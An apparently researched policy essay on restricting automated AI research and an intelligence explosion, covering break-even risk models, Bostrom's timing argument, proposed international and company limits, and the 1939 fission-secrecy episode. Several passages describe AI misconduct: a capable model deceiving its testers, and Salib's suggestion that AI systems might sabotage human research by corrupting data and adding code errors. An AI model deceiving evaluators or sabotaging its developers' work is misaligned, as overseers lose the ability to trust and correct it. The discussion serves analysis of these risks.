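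The incident shows that control is imperfect, but it is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Opinions on that likelihood differ enormously. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Someone who considers the danger negligible will think a restriction would prevent nothing.

An early explosion could also make biological attacks harder to defend against, whatever goals the AI systems have. Fist and Khan note that AI can already help design working viruses, and that biological attack may stay easier than defence. Software companies can use a new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get access to it. But protective equipment and vaccines take longer to produce, so faster AI progress would leave defenders further behind.

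### What the time is supposed to buy

Most of the extra time would go to alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, so he wants AI systems to do much of this work under supervision. There is some evidence that they can. Fist and Khan cite an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, in which the company's models improved performance by 97%. Two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time, five to seven days.

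That was a single problem, and progress on it was easy to score. The most important question for an explosion is whether a system cleverer than its examiners is hiding something from them, and answers to that are much harder to score. Still, the result suggests that the amount of research matters more than the number of years. A restriction that let thousands of AI systems work on alignment could achieve more in two years than a total ban would in ten.

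How long a restriction has to last depends on how hard alignment is. Barnett and Scher accept that the worldwide halt they want might have to last decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think people are not intelligent enough to solve the problem and should use the time to make smarter people. Carlsmith expects making smarter people to take more than a decade if it relies on biology, because researchers would have to develop the method, produce the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the work. Copying human brains into software would remove the last of these delays, but he thinks it is still far off and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

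A restriction could also give developers more time to test weaker systems. Davidson proposed that companies watch for two warning signs. One is software progress in under 18 months that would have taken three years at the 2020–2023 rate. The other is a model that can do a wide range of difficult AI research tasks by itself. A company that saw either sign would pause unless it had protections such as outside approval for its riskiest decisions, security good enough to stop a government from stealing the model, and an explicit speed limit.

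The first of Davidson's signs amounts to a doubling of the pace of software progress. METR's recent estimate for Anthropic comes close to that, though METR used a later baseline and measured overall capability, not software progress alone. So whether the protections are ready is now an urgent question for at least one company.

Tests on weaker systems may fail to reveal the faults of stronger ones. A model that cannot deceive its testers will pass a test for deception, but a more capable successor may pass by deceiving them. Slowing down would allow developers to take smaller steps between models, which would make a surprise less likely. But many small steps can still add up to a large risk. For example, ten steps that each carry a 2% chance of catastrophe carry a combined chance of about 18%.

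Governments also need time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic is among those setting the pace of AI development, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Fist and Khan want the United States government to start preparing now by requiring information about automated AI research, hiring people who can understand it, and developing ways to check whether other countries are keeping to an agreement. But if governments and researchers did nothing with the extra time, the explosion would be just as dangerous when it came.

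### Safety research that needs advanced systems

A restriction could also hinder the safety research it is meant to make time for. Engineers cannot fully test how a very capable system behaves until it is built. If the decisive safety problems appear only in such systems, a ban on building them would leave researchers studying systems that don't have those problems.

Carlsmith proposes restraining development in stages. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, then study the new systems before going further. This fits the evidence better than a single long pause would, because nobody knows in advance which problems will appear at which level. Meanwhile, there is plenty of work to do on existing models, because their developers still do not understand why the models behave as they do.

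A serious weakness of this arrangement is that an AI workforce that can do alignment research can probably also do research that makes AI more capable, using the same chips and much of the same knowledge. A government that allowed alignment research would have to make sure that nobody used it as cover for capabilities research. It would also need to be able to approve requests, since developers who could never obtain approval would have less reason to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid these difficulties by calling for a ban on research into better AI methods, but this would mean a delay of decades.

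### When is a breakable restriction worth having?

Even a well-designed restriction might fail, and a failed restriction could be worse than none. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is:

- 20% with no restriction;
- 10% if a restriction holds until safety methods are ready;
- 35% if a less careful group breaks the restriction and sets off the explosion.

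Let q be the probability that the restriction holds. The overall risk, in percent, is then:

risk = 10q + 35(1 − q) = 35 − 25q

The restriction brings the risk below 20%, the level without it, only if q, the chance that it holds, is above 0.6. If that chance is 90%, the risk falls to 12.5%. If it is 50%, the risk rises to 22.5%, and the world would be safer without the restriction.

The same method works for any three risks: N with no restriction, H if the restriction holds and B if it breaks. As long as H is lower than both N and B, the restriction lowers the risk when q is greater than (B − N)/(B − H). The table keeps N at 20% and H at 10%.

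| Risk if someone breaks the restriction | Chance of holding that the restriction needs |
|---|---|
| 20% or less | any chance above zero |
| 25% | more than 33% |
| 35% | more than 60% |
| 50% | more than 75% |

The objection that secret projects would carry on regardless therefore depends on both q and B. It succeeds only if cheating is likely enough and also makes the outcome bad enough. If a broken restriction is no more dangerous than an unrestricted race, even a small chance of success makes the restriction worth trying, leaving aside its other downsides.

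B would probably be higher than N. A restriction holds back the developers who obey it, so the first to reach the trigger would be someone willing to ignore the rules. A secret group could not ask outside experts to check its work, and it would hurry for fear of being discovered.

But the group would have fewer chips and people, so it would probably arrive later. By then it could use several more years of published safety research, if it chose to. Carlsmith suggests that the safety standards could be relaxed if unapproved projects were catching up, so that careful developers could stay ahead. A restriction that fails after five years of useful work might therefore leave the world better off than no restriction.

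In Carlsmith's illustrative example of a race between two countries, the risk of extinction is 50% if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival wins whenever a restriction fails, the restriction lowers the risk as long as it has more than a 20% chance of holding. This threshold is low because winning the race is almost as dangerous as losing it in his example.

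How long a restriction could last depends partly on how quickly methods improve. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leaders' compute would match them in a little over two years if the leaders made no further progress, and a group with a hundredth would need about four and a half. The estimate's 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, which gives a range of about one and a half to four years for the first group. Secret research might well go more slowly, since fewer people would be publishing ideas to copy, or faster if AI systems did most of it. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could maintain a restriction for at least a few years but would struggle to do so for decades.

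### What happens when the restriction ends?

If a restriction stops large training runs but factories keep making chips, developers accumulate computing capacity that they aren't allowed to use for those runs. This is called a compute overhang. When the restriction ends, they can use all of it at once.

In his 2023 talk, Davidson said that the compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. If available compute kept growing at that rate through a three-year pause, the first training run afterwards could be 64 times as large as the last one before it. If a company instead used the 64-fold increase to run more AI researchers, research would be about 23 times as fast as before, under the growth model with a = 0.75. Lifting the restriction could then cause the sudden explosion it was meant to prevent.

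The overhang removes developers' chance to test systems at the levels in between. Without a pause, they would have had the same number of chips by the end of the three years, but they would have passed through those levels on the way and could have tested a system at each.

A government could reduce the problem by limiting the production of chips as well as their use, or by gradually raising the permitted size of training runs. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train better models, although they would still want many to serve customers. Carlsmith's staged approach helps too, because it doesn't have everyone start again on the same day.

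All of these solutions require someone to control how the restriction ends. If an agreement collapses because a major country walks out, nobody will raise the limit gradually. The overhang therefore matters most when a restriction breaks, and it is a reason to set B higher. Ideas can pile up too, so limiting chips will not remove the jump if researchers keep discovering better methods that they are not allowed to use at scale.

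### The cost of waiting, in lives

If superintelligence could cure most diseases, delaying it would let people die whom it could have saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when:

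(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom later modeled how long a temporary restriction should last if each year of safety work reduces the risk but ordinary deaths continue. In most cases the best delay is less than ten years. It is short when safety research progresses very quickly, because the danger soon becomes small, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when progress is moderate. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the best delay, because the extra centuries of life then count for less.

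Carlsmith accepts this reasoning but disagrees with Bostrom about the yearly death rate. Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years of life implies a rate of 2.5%. Carlsmith uses 0.75%, which is about 60 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. For a delay of a few years, Carlsmith's figure seems better because it is the proportion of people who actually die each year. Bostrom's figure spreads everyone's death evenly over time, so it counts many deaths decades too early.

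The difference greatly affects the example with a 20% risk. Suppose that a restriction were certain to hold and to cut the risk to 10%, that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that a safe superintelligence would end all other deaths. At an annual death rate of 0.75%, any delay of up to about 15 years would improve the chance of survival for a person alive today. At 2.5%, the limit is under five years.

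Deaths during the delay also mean that a restriction must be more likely to hold to be worthwhile. With a five-year delay and a death rate of 0.75%, the break-even probability rises from 60% to 69%, if a broken restriction causes no delay. At a death rate of 2.5%, even a restriction certain to hold would not be worth a five-year delay.

All of these calculations count only people who are alive now. Including later generations changes the answer, because extinction would prevent their lives, while a few years' delay would matter little to them. The main danger in waiting is then that something else destroys civilisation first. Carlsmith puts the chance of this at about 0.1% a year. At that rate, halving a 20% risk would justify a delay of more than a century. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can make sense from this point of view. When a critic on the forum LessWrong objected to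 the narrow focus of his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the reply was that it explored one moral view, not necessarily the correct one. Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

Delay has downsides on either view, so demanding proof of complete safety would go too far. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Carlsmith also criticises advocates who would keep a restriction in place at a risk of 1% or less without asking how quickly that risk was still falling.

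A narrow restriction would lead to fewer deaths than these models predict. Fist and Khan argue that limiting automated AI research need not slow innovation overall, because companies could put the same people and chips to work on medicine and other fields. Their example is AlphaFold, a specialised AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Carlsmith expects the trade-off to be harsher than supporters of specialised AI tend to hope.

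In many cases, Bostrom prefers moving quickly to a highly capable system and then pausing briefly before using it fully. During the pause, safety researchers would have the most relevant system to study. But to prevent an explosion, the pause would have to cover the company's own research as well as public release.

### Who holds the power to restrict?

One of Carlsmith's main worries about restraint is that a body strong enough to stop AI research everywhere could abuse its power. He thinks this risk is manageable within a country, because a regulator can approve technology without owning it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but does not build them. No such neutral regulator exists between countries. Governments might merge their AI projects into one or let the strongest country impose the rules by force, and either outcome could leave a few people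 in control of the most powerful technology in the world.

Barnett and Scher favour a halt, but they rate the chance that it would lock the world into a bad permanent state, such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium. They give the same rating to carrying on with light regulation, and rate the chance as high for a race led by the United States government. These ratings are their own judgments, but an explosion could concentrate power even if research were not restricted. Fist and Khan warn that if progress became much faster, the time between a company's first internal use of a model and its public release could give that company a huge advantage over everyone else.

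Safeguards such as expiry dates and divided oversight would make abuse harder, but they can also make the restriction less likely to hold. To be highly confident that nobody anywhere was working on forbidden methods, a government would need surveillance that Carlsmith calls extremely scary. In the break-even example, more surveillance might raise q but also increase the chance of a different disaster that the 10% does not include. For that reason, a weaker restriction could sometimes be better.

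A restriction could also shift power between countries. If democracies slowed down and authoritarian states did not, the authoritarian states could gain a lasting military advantage. Carlsmith thinks advocates of AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. The risk is clearly greatest if a restriction binds only one side.

Fist and Khan add that if governments don't prepare, frightened politicians could pass crude laws in a crisis. The two cite a recently proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow useful work along with AI research. This is a reason to design a restriction early, even for people who hope never to use it.

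### Is slower growth really safer?

Some economists doubt that slowing technology makes the world safer. In a 2020 model that Bostrom summarises, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten that period and improve the chance of long-term survival, even if it raised the danger for a while.

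The argument works best for dangers that continue year after year, such as nuclear war. Taking a single dangerous step sooner does not make it safer, and an intelligence explosion is mostly a danger of this kind. Slowing AI research would still prolong exposure to the continuing dangers, and existing AI could increase them by helping more people design viruses. If the risk from these dangers rose to 1% a year, the delay worth accepting in the example would shrink from more than a century to about 12 years.

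A later explosion is also different from a slower one. Slow progress gives engineers time to correct mistakes and outsiders time to step in. But it also gives society time to become dependent on AI, and each year without disaster makes warnings easier to dismiss. More groups may also have come close to triggering an explosion by then, and any of them could make a serious mistake. These are reasons to doubt that slow progress is automatically safe, but not reasons to think a sudden explosion would be safer.

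### Would AI systems restrain themselves?

A restriction might be unnecessary if AI systems refused to build their successors. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that many of them would have good reason to refuse. People fear that a more capable AI might pursue goals of its own and push them aside, and an AI system with goals would face the same threat from an improved version of itself.

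Giving the successor the same training would not remove the threat, because training does not reliably produce the intended goal. Salib describes an AI that researchers trained to open chests with keys in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. It had apparently learned to value the keys themselves. An AI could not be sure that its successor would avoid a similar mistake.

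Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a successor with different goals, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib considers all six possible orders.

| Order of abilities | What the AI would do | Salib's first estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improve itself, then stop until it can align a successor | Moderate |
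| Improve, align, recognise | Improve itself without stopping | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Wait until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Wait until it has both other abilities | Low |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improve itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third row is by far the most likely. Most people can understand why a misaligned AI would be dangerous, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. The worrying last row would be likely only if alignment were easier than improving AI, and in that case people should be able to solve alignment too. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems have any influence over it.

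So far, people have largely decided whether AI models help build their successors. At Anthropic, models do this work because people tell them to, and the work has sped up. Salib acknowledges that people might push ahead anyway, and he excludes from his argument AI tools that don't understand their own goals. Those two exceptions may well cover the first intelligence explosion. His argument is much stronger against the older scenario in which a lone AI decides for itself to become superintelligent.

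A LessWrong reply to *On the Adolescence of Technology* makes a similar argument but is less reassuring about the pause. It argues that an AI somewhat smarter than people would recognise the danger of building one much smarter than itself, and so would put off full self-improvement. It would still overtake humanity in every important ability it could gain without that danger. The reply also suggests that an AI might find partial solutions to alignment more easily than people do, because it is software. Its pause could then be short.

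Salib's pause would also end once an AI learned to align successors with its own goals, which might not be ours. People would benefit only if they solved alignment first, so they would still need to use the pause for safety research. He suggests that AI systems might also stop humans from building better ones by corrupting the humans' data and adding errors to their code. That could delay an explosion, but only because people had already lost control of the systems doing their research.

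## Which research would have to be restricted?

Proposed restrictions differ in what they cover. Some would stop the large training runs that produce better models. Others would allow the runs but keep the best models from doing AI research, or limit how fast they do it. AI companies have also set thresholds for themselves. These rules would address different triggers, so a rule that works well against one may do nothing about another.

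### A halt on training and research

The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft sorts training runs by the total number of calculations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs):

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
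- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs the coalition's approval, and the coalition monitors the run.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.

A thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, which is typical for training, would reach the upper limit in about a month. The limit is low by present standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, used about four times as much computation, and OpenAI's openly published gpt-oss-120B used about five times as much. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how large a run has to be before the result is dangerous. Negotiators could change it, and so could the coalition once the agreement was in force.

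The draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of top speed, they would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. An unregistered group could therefore carry out a run that should have had approval, but it would struggle to complete a banned one. A hundred such groups could in principle reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days by linking their chips over the internet.

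If the trigger is a very large training run, these limits would cover it, but they would weaken as methods improved. Carlsmith estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a legal run could have matched DeepSeek-R1 by the spring of 2026. After about four and a half years, a run small enough to need no approval could match what a run at the upper limit can achieve today.

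The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. It covers work that leads towards superintelligence, such as better training algorithms. It also covers work that would make the agreement harder to verify, such as an efficient way to link thousands of small, unregistered groups of chips. It would ban some of this research and allow the rest under controls.

The research ban would be almost the only safeguard against small experiments. Peter Barnett, who helped write the draft, estimated that about half of the innovations behind two large language models took less computing power than eight H100s provide. Anyone could own enough hardware for those experiments without registering it. The ban would make the experiments illegal but not difficult, though it would probably deter people with careers to lose.

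The gradual trigger is harder for the draft to address now than it was in 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop development before any AI system could automate AI research. They called their plan technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. Since then, AI systems have taken over about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work, with only high-level human supervision. A halt now would leave those systems in existence.

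The draft is meant to preserve access to current, safe AI applications, so someone would have to decide whether a model that can do AI research counts as one. If it does, a company could set thousands of copies to work on better algorithms without any new training run. Monitoring the chips might not reveal this, because the monitoring in the draft is meant first to distinguish training from the use of existing models, and a model doing AI research would mostly count as use.

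### Keeping the best models out of AI research

A narrower rule would allow new models but limit their use in building successors. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, proposed this kind of limit in an open letter to governments and AI developers on 14 September 2026. According to *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), he urged countries to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers know how to make it safe. Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, endorsed the call. He also wanted governments to invest in verification hardware for a later agreement between the United States and China.

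Press reports on the letter gave more space to its other demands. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) lists mandatory reporting of serious incidents, verification of what AI systems can do, and checks on their effect on human rights. The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) quotes Türk's complaint that humanity is "almost entirely reliant on a small number of powerful companies" to make the right choices.

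A limit on recursive self-improvement would forbid different research depending on how the term is defined. Anthropic's strict definition requires full autonomy, and no company is known to have a system that meets it, so a ban on such systems would change nothing today. A ban under the broader definition would also cover people who use AI assistants to write the code for the next model. This would stop most programming at Anthropic, where Claude already writes the large majority of the code. A workable limit would have to fall between these, perhaps by capping the share of research that AI systems complete without close supervision.

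Such a rule would interrupt the loop but still let companies train larger models, sell them and use them to study diseases. Human researchers could also continue to improve AI. In the growth model, research labour would stay roughly where it was when the rule began, so progress would continue but gradually slow.

The main danger comes when the rule ends or someone breaks it. Companies that obeyed it would have better models, possibly good enough to replace their research staff, and could start using them for research the same day. A cap on training makes this jump in research labour smaller because it stops companies from building those better models. The two rules would work better together than either alone.

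In June 2026 Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, proposed a more precise version, in which the company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else had access to it (thread reproduced in Willison 2026). Howard reasoned that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition" and that no company could build up a dangerous lead. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite, by using its best model for its own research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down himself and would prefer to open up self-improvement to as many people as possible. He aimed the proposal at companies that call for a slowdown while they hold the best model.

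The frontier would still advance under Howard's rule, though probably more slowly. The leader could continue its research with people and its older models. Its rivals could use the top model to catch up, and the first to overtake the leader would replace it.

Suppose a company progresses at speed 2 when it uses the best model for research and at speed 1 when it doesn't. The rule slows the leader from speed 2 to speed 1, so a rival six months behind (measured in progress at speed 1) and still moving at speed 2 catches up after six months. The two companies then keep swapping places, and each spends half its time under the restriction, so the frontier moves at an average speed of 1.5. With three companies level at the front, the average is about 1.67, and with ten it is 1.9. The rule would therefore slow a race with one clear leader much more than a close race.

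The example leaves out the incentive for companies to stay slightly behind if the leader loses the right to use its best research tool, which could make the race quite slow. But a company could also hide its best model to avoid the top ranking. A ranking of public models would have missed the unreleased ones behind Anthropic's recent acceleration. A model that everyone can use for research is also available to people who want to design a virus, unless its developer can block that use while still allowing the research.

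### A speed limit

Chan and colleagues would let automated AI research continue under certain conditions. Before a company expanded this research, a government could require close monitoring of the AI systems doing the work, or ask the company to consult outsiders. A government could also limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. Some systems might have to run on networks with no outside connection. Governments and data-centre operators could also prepare ways to pause particular research jobs without stopping the data centre's other work.

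These conditions suit the gradual trigger and leave researchers free to choose their topics, but they do little about a small experiment by someone outside the regulated companies. Chan and colleagues think strong reporting and auditing rules are most justified for companies at the frontier of AI research ability, or above a set level of it. A speed limit with the same boundary would exempt most universities and small firms.

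A regulator could limit either the results of automated research or the resources that go into it. Safety depends on the results, but they are visible only afterwards, so the regulator would find out about a violation long after it had happened. METR, for example, spent 11 weeks on its assessment of Anthropic. In that time, a company progressing at twice the old pace makes about five months' worth of progress, and at ten times the old pace it makes more than two years' worth.

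Companies could instead take one step at a time and wait for an assessment before the next. If a discovery unexpectedly took a model past the limit, its developer would have to shelve the model until the next period. The developer could not use it for internal research either, since the next acceleration would come from that research.

A limit on resources, such as the number of chips AI researchers may use, is easier to apply in advance. But the regulator would have to keep tightening it as software improved, at a rate that depends on the uncertain value of r.

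A uniform limit on growth also protects whoever is ahead, because nobody else is allowed to grow fast enough to catch up. A limit that applied only at the frontier would let others catch up, but then more companies would be close to triggering an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except its favourite.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

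The leading AI companies already have written rules about self-improvement, which governments might copy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with strong security.

OpenAI's "Critical" level means fully automated AI research. One sign is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The other is that models improve by a full generation in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. At this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security.

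The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches the lower one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the higher one when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. DeepMind recommends stronger security against theft at each level. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities, even if they are never released.

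Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the earlier pace. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suggested a factor of three in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), as a speed that companies would promise not to exceed without sufficient safeguards. OpenAI sets its "Critical" level at a factor of five. These numbers have different baselines and measure somewhat different things, so they are only roughly comparable.

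Once AI systems do all the research, progress could go from two to five times its original speed in about six months, based on the growth model with the average estimates of a and b from earlier. If a is 0.75 and r stays the same, this takes about ten months. Going from five to ten times the original speed takes another two or three months. OpenAI's speed-based sign requires several months of sustained acceleration, so progress could be twice as fast as the threshold by the time OpenAI was certain the sign had appeared. OpenAI might notice the other sign, a superhuman research agent, in time if it had a test that could recognise one.

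That condition is becoming difficult to meet. Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports, in which it argues how dangerous its models are. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the second of these, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence because models were scoring near the top of its best tests of research tasks. Such scores can't show whether a model is just below a threshold or far above it. A company then has to judge by the pace of its own progress, which reflects a model's abilities only after the model has been put to work.

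Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged this growing uncertainty. METR's later estimate of the company's pace is centred on Anthropic's threshold, but the plausible range extends well to either side. Anthropic may plausibly have crossed the threshold, but METR's estimate is not enough to establish whether it has, particularly because the threshold also requires that AI be the cause.

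Outside review has had some effect. Anthropic gave METR additional unpublished material before METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report. METR found the company's case inadequate. It then issued an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines described in that update. METR planned to review the report again if those changes affected its opinion.

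In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi was at first sceptical of such reports but came to think they reveal a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. This favourable judgment assumes Anthropic isn't leaving out the worst of it.

A company's own threshold can be more precise than a law, because its staff know how the research works. But the company also decides whether it has crossed the line, and it can rewrite the policy. If one company stops and its competitors don't, one of them will still reach the trigger later.

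### One improvement with three uses

Suppose an engineer finds a way to run a large language model with half the computing power and no loss of quality. The work needed no large training run and was meant to lower the price for customers.

Safety researchers would welcome the method too. They could run twice as many tests on the same chips, or have a second copy of a model monitor everything the first one does. But a company could also use the method to double its number of AI researchers. With the earlier values of a = 0.75 and b = 0.5, this would speed up progress by a net 19% or so. A few such discoveries in a row would be a small part of an intelligence explosion.

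Neither the engineer's intention nor the subject of the research helps much in classifying this work. Banning all efficiency research would stop the cheapest way to make AI more useful and some of the safety work that justified the delay, but allowing it would leave a large loophole.

| Rule | May people look for the method? | May a company use it for customers? | May it use the method to run more AI researchers? |
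|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restrictions on research into AI methods | No, or only with approval | Only if the authorities allow it | No |
| Limit on using the best models for AI research | Yes, if those models don't do the research | Yes | Only within the limit |
| Speed limit | Yes | Yes | Until overall progress reaches the limit |
| Company threshold | Yes | Yes | Until the company decides that it has crossed the threshold |

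The table applies the rules to an invented case, and a real rule could include exceptions. The draft agreement's controlled class might suit this method, since an authority could let companies use it inside monitored data centres without publishing it. Keeping it secret matters because, once it was public, 16 unregistered chips could run as many copies of a model as 32 could before. But the authority would have to examine many commercial improvements, and more people would learn how each one works.

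If a government regulates how ideas are used, it doesn't have to decide in advance what each idea is for. For example, it could limit how much text AI models may produce for AI research, instead of the number of chips. If the limit were 500 million tokens a day, enough for about 1,000 AI researchers by the earlier estimate, the engineer's discovery would not let a company run any more of them. It would free half of their chips for customers, or for safety research if the rule exempted it.

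A limit on the tokens used for AI research fits this case better than any cap on hardware, but it would still have to fall over time, because a more capable model gets more research done with the same number of tokens. Companies would also have to report honestly which tokens served which purpose. The same system might look for faults in a model and then use what it learned to make the model stronger. A strict regulator could count both uses towards the limit, but that would slow safety research. Exempting safety research would require someone to read a sample of the work, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

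### What present law covers

Existing law is mostly about disclosure, and it covers public products better than internal research. Chan and colleagues looked at rules in California, New York and the European Union and concluded that current reporting frameworks either cover the internal use of AI for research inadequately or don't say which measurements a company must report.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, comes closest. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months. But the act doesn't limit how much of a company's research is done by AI systems or how fast its models improve, and a company can meet these requirements without disclosing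 either.

It isn't clear how far European Union law applies. The AI Act exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Its introductory text also exempts a company's own model from the rules for general-purpose AI if the company uses it only for internal processes that don't affect people's rights and aren't essential for providing a product or service to others. A model used only to design next year's product might count as essential to that product or as a purely internal tool.

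In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), Kwon and Casper describe three general problems with the American and European rules of 2025. The rules' scope is ambiguous enough that internal systems can escape them. Companies check compliance at particular times, but an internal system may change continuously. And regulators know far less than the companies about which systems are running internally. Automated research makes the second problem worse, because a system that passes a check in January may have helped build a replacement by March.

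Chan and colleagues want governments to consider standard reports on the share of research contributions that AI systems make, the pace of improvement in algorithms, and incidents involving internal systems. Companies would also explain how they decide to expand their internal use of AI systems as researchers, and who oversees those systems when the stakes are high. The reports could also include the spending data needed to estimate r. Some companies already publish parts of this, but they choose their own measures, so outsiders can't easily compare companies. These reports would not restrict any research, but a speed limit would be unenforceable without them, and a legislature could require them now without first deciding which research is too dangerous.

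## Have scientists held back dangerous experiments before?

No government has yet put such limits on automated AI research, so the evidence on whether researchers would obey them has to come from other sciences, and there isn't much of it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* lists only six cases that somewhat resemble AI development and in which private actors restrained a risky technology with little government involvement. Katja Grace studied two of them for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2015, with AI in mind: the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign to keep nuclear fission secret, and the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering.

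### Fission, 1939–1940

Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled the Nazis to England, realised in 1933 that if an atom struck by one neutron released two, the reaction could spread from atom to atom and release enormous energy. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. The historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science. They also thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind.

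In January 1939, Szilard learned in New York that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the chain reaction would work and taking precautions. Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, promising a telegram if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Weeks passed without a telegram, and in March the French published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

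A chain reaction also depends on how many neutrons each fission releases, and nobody had published that number. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay Columbia's papers. On 31 March Szilard's circle telegraphed a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists supported the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr accepted it despite his doubts.

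Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, and like Fermi and Bohr he thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. He strongly doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees. If others published first, his group might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, and a mistaken press report had made it look as if the Americans had already published. Columbia held back its results for only a few weeks. Joliot-Curie's group published its estimate of three to four neutrons per fission in *Nature* on 22 April. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

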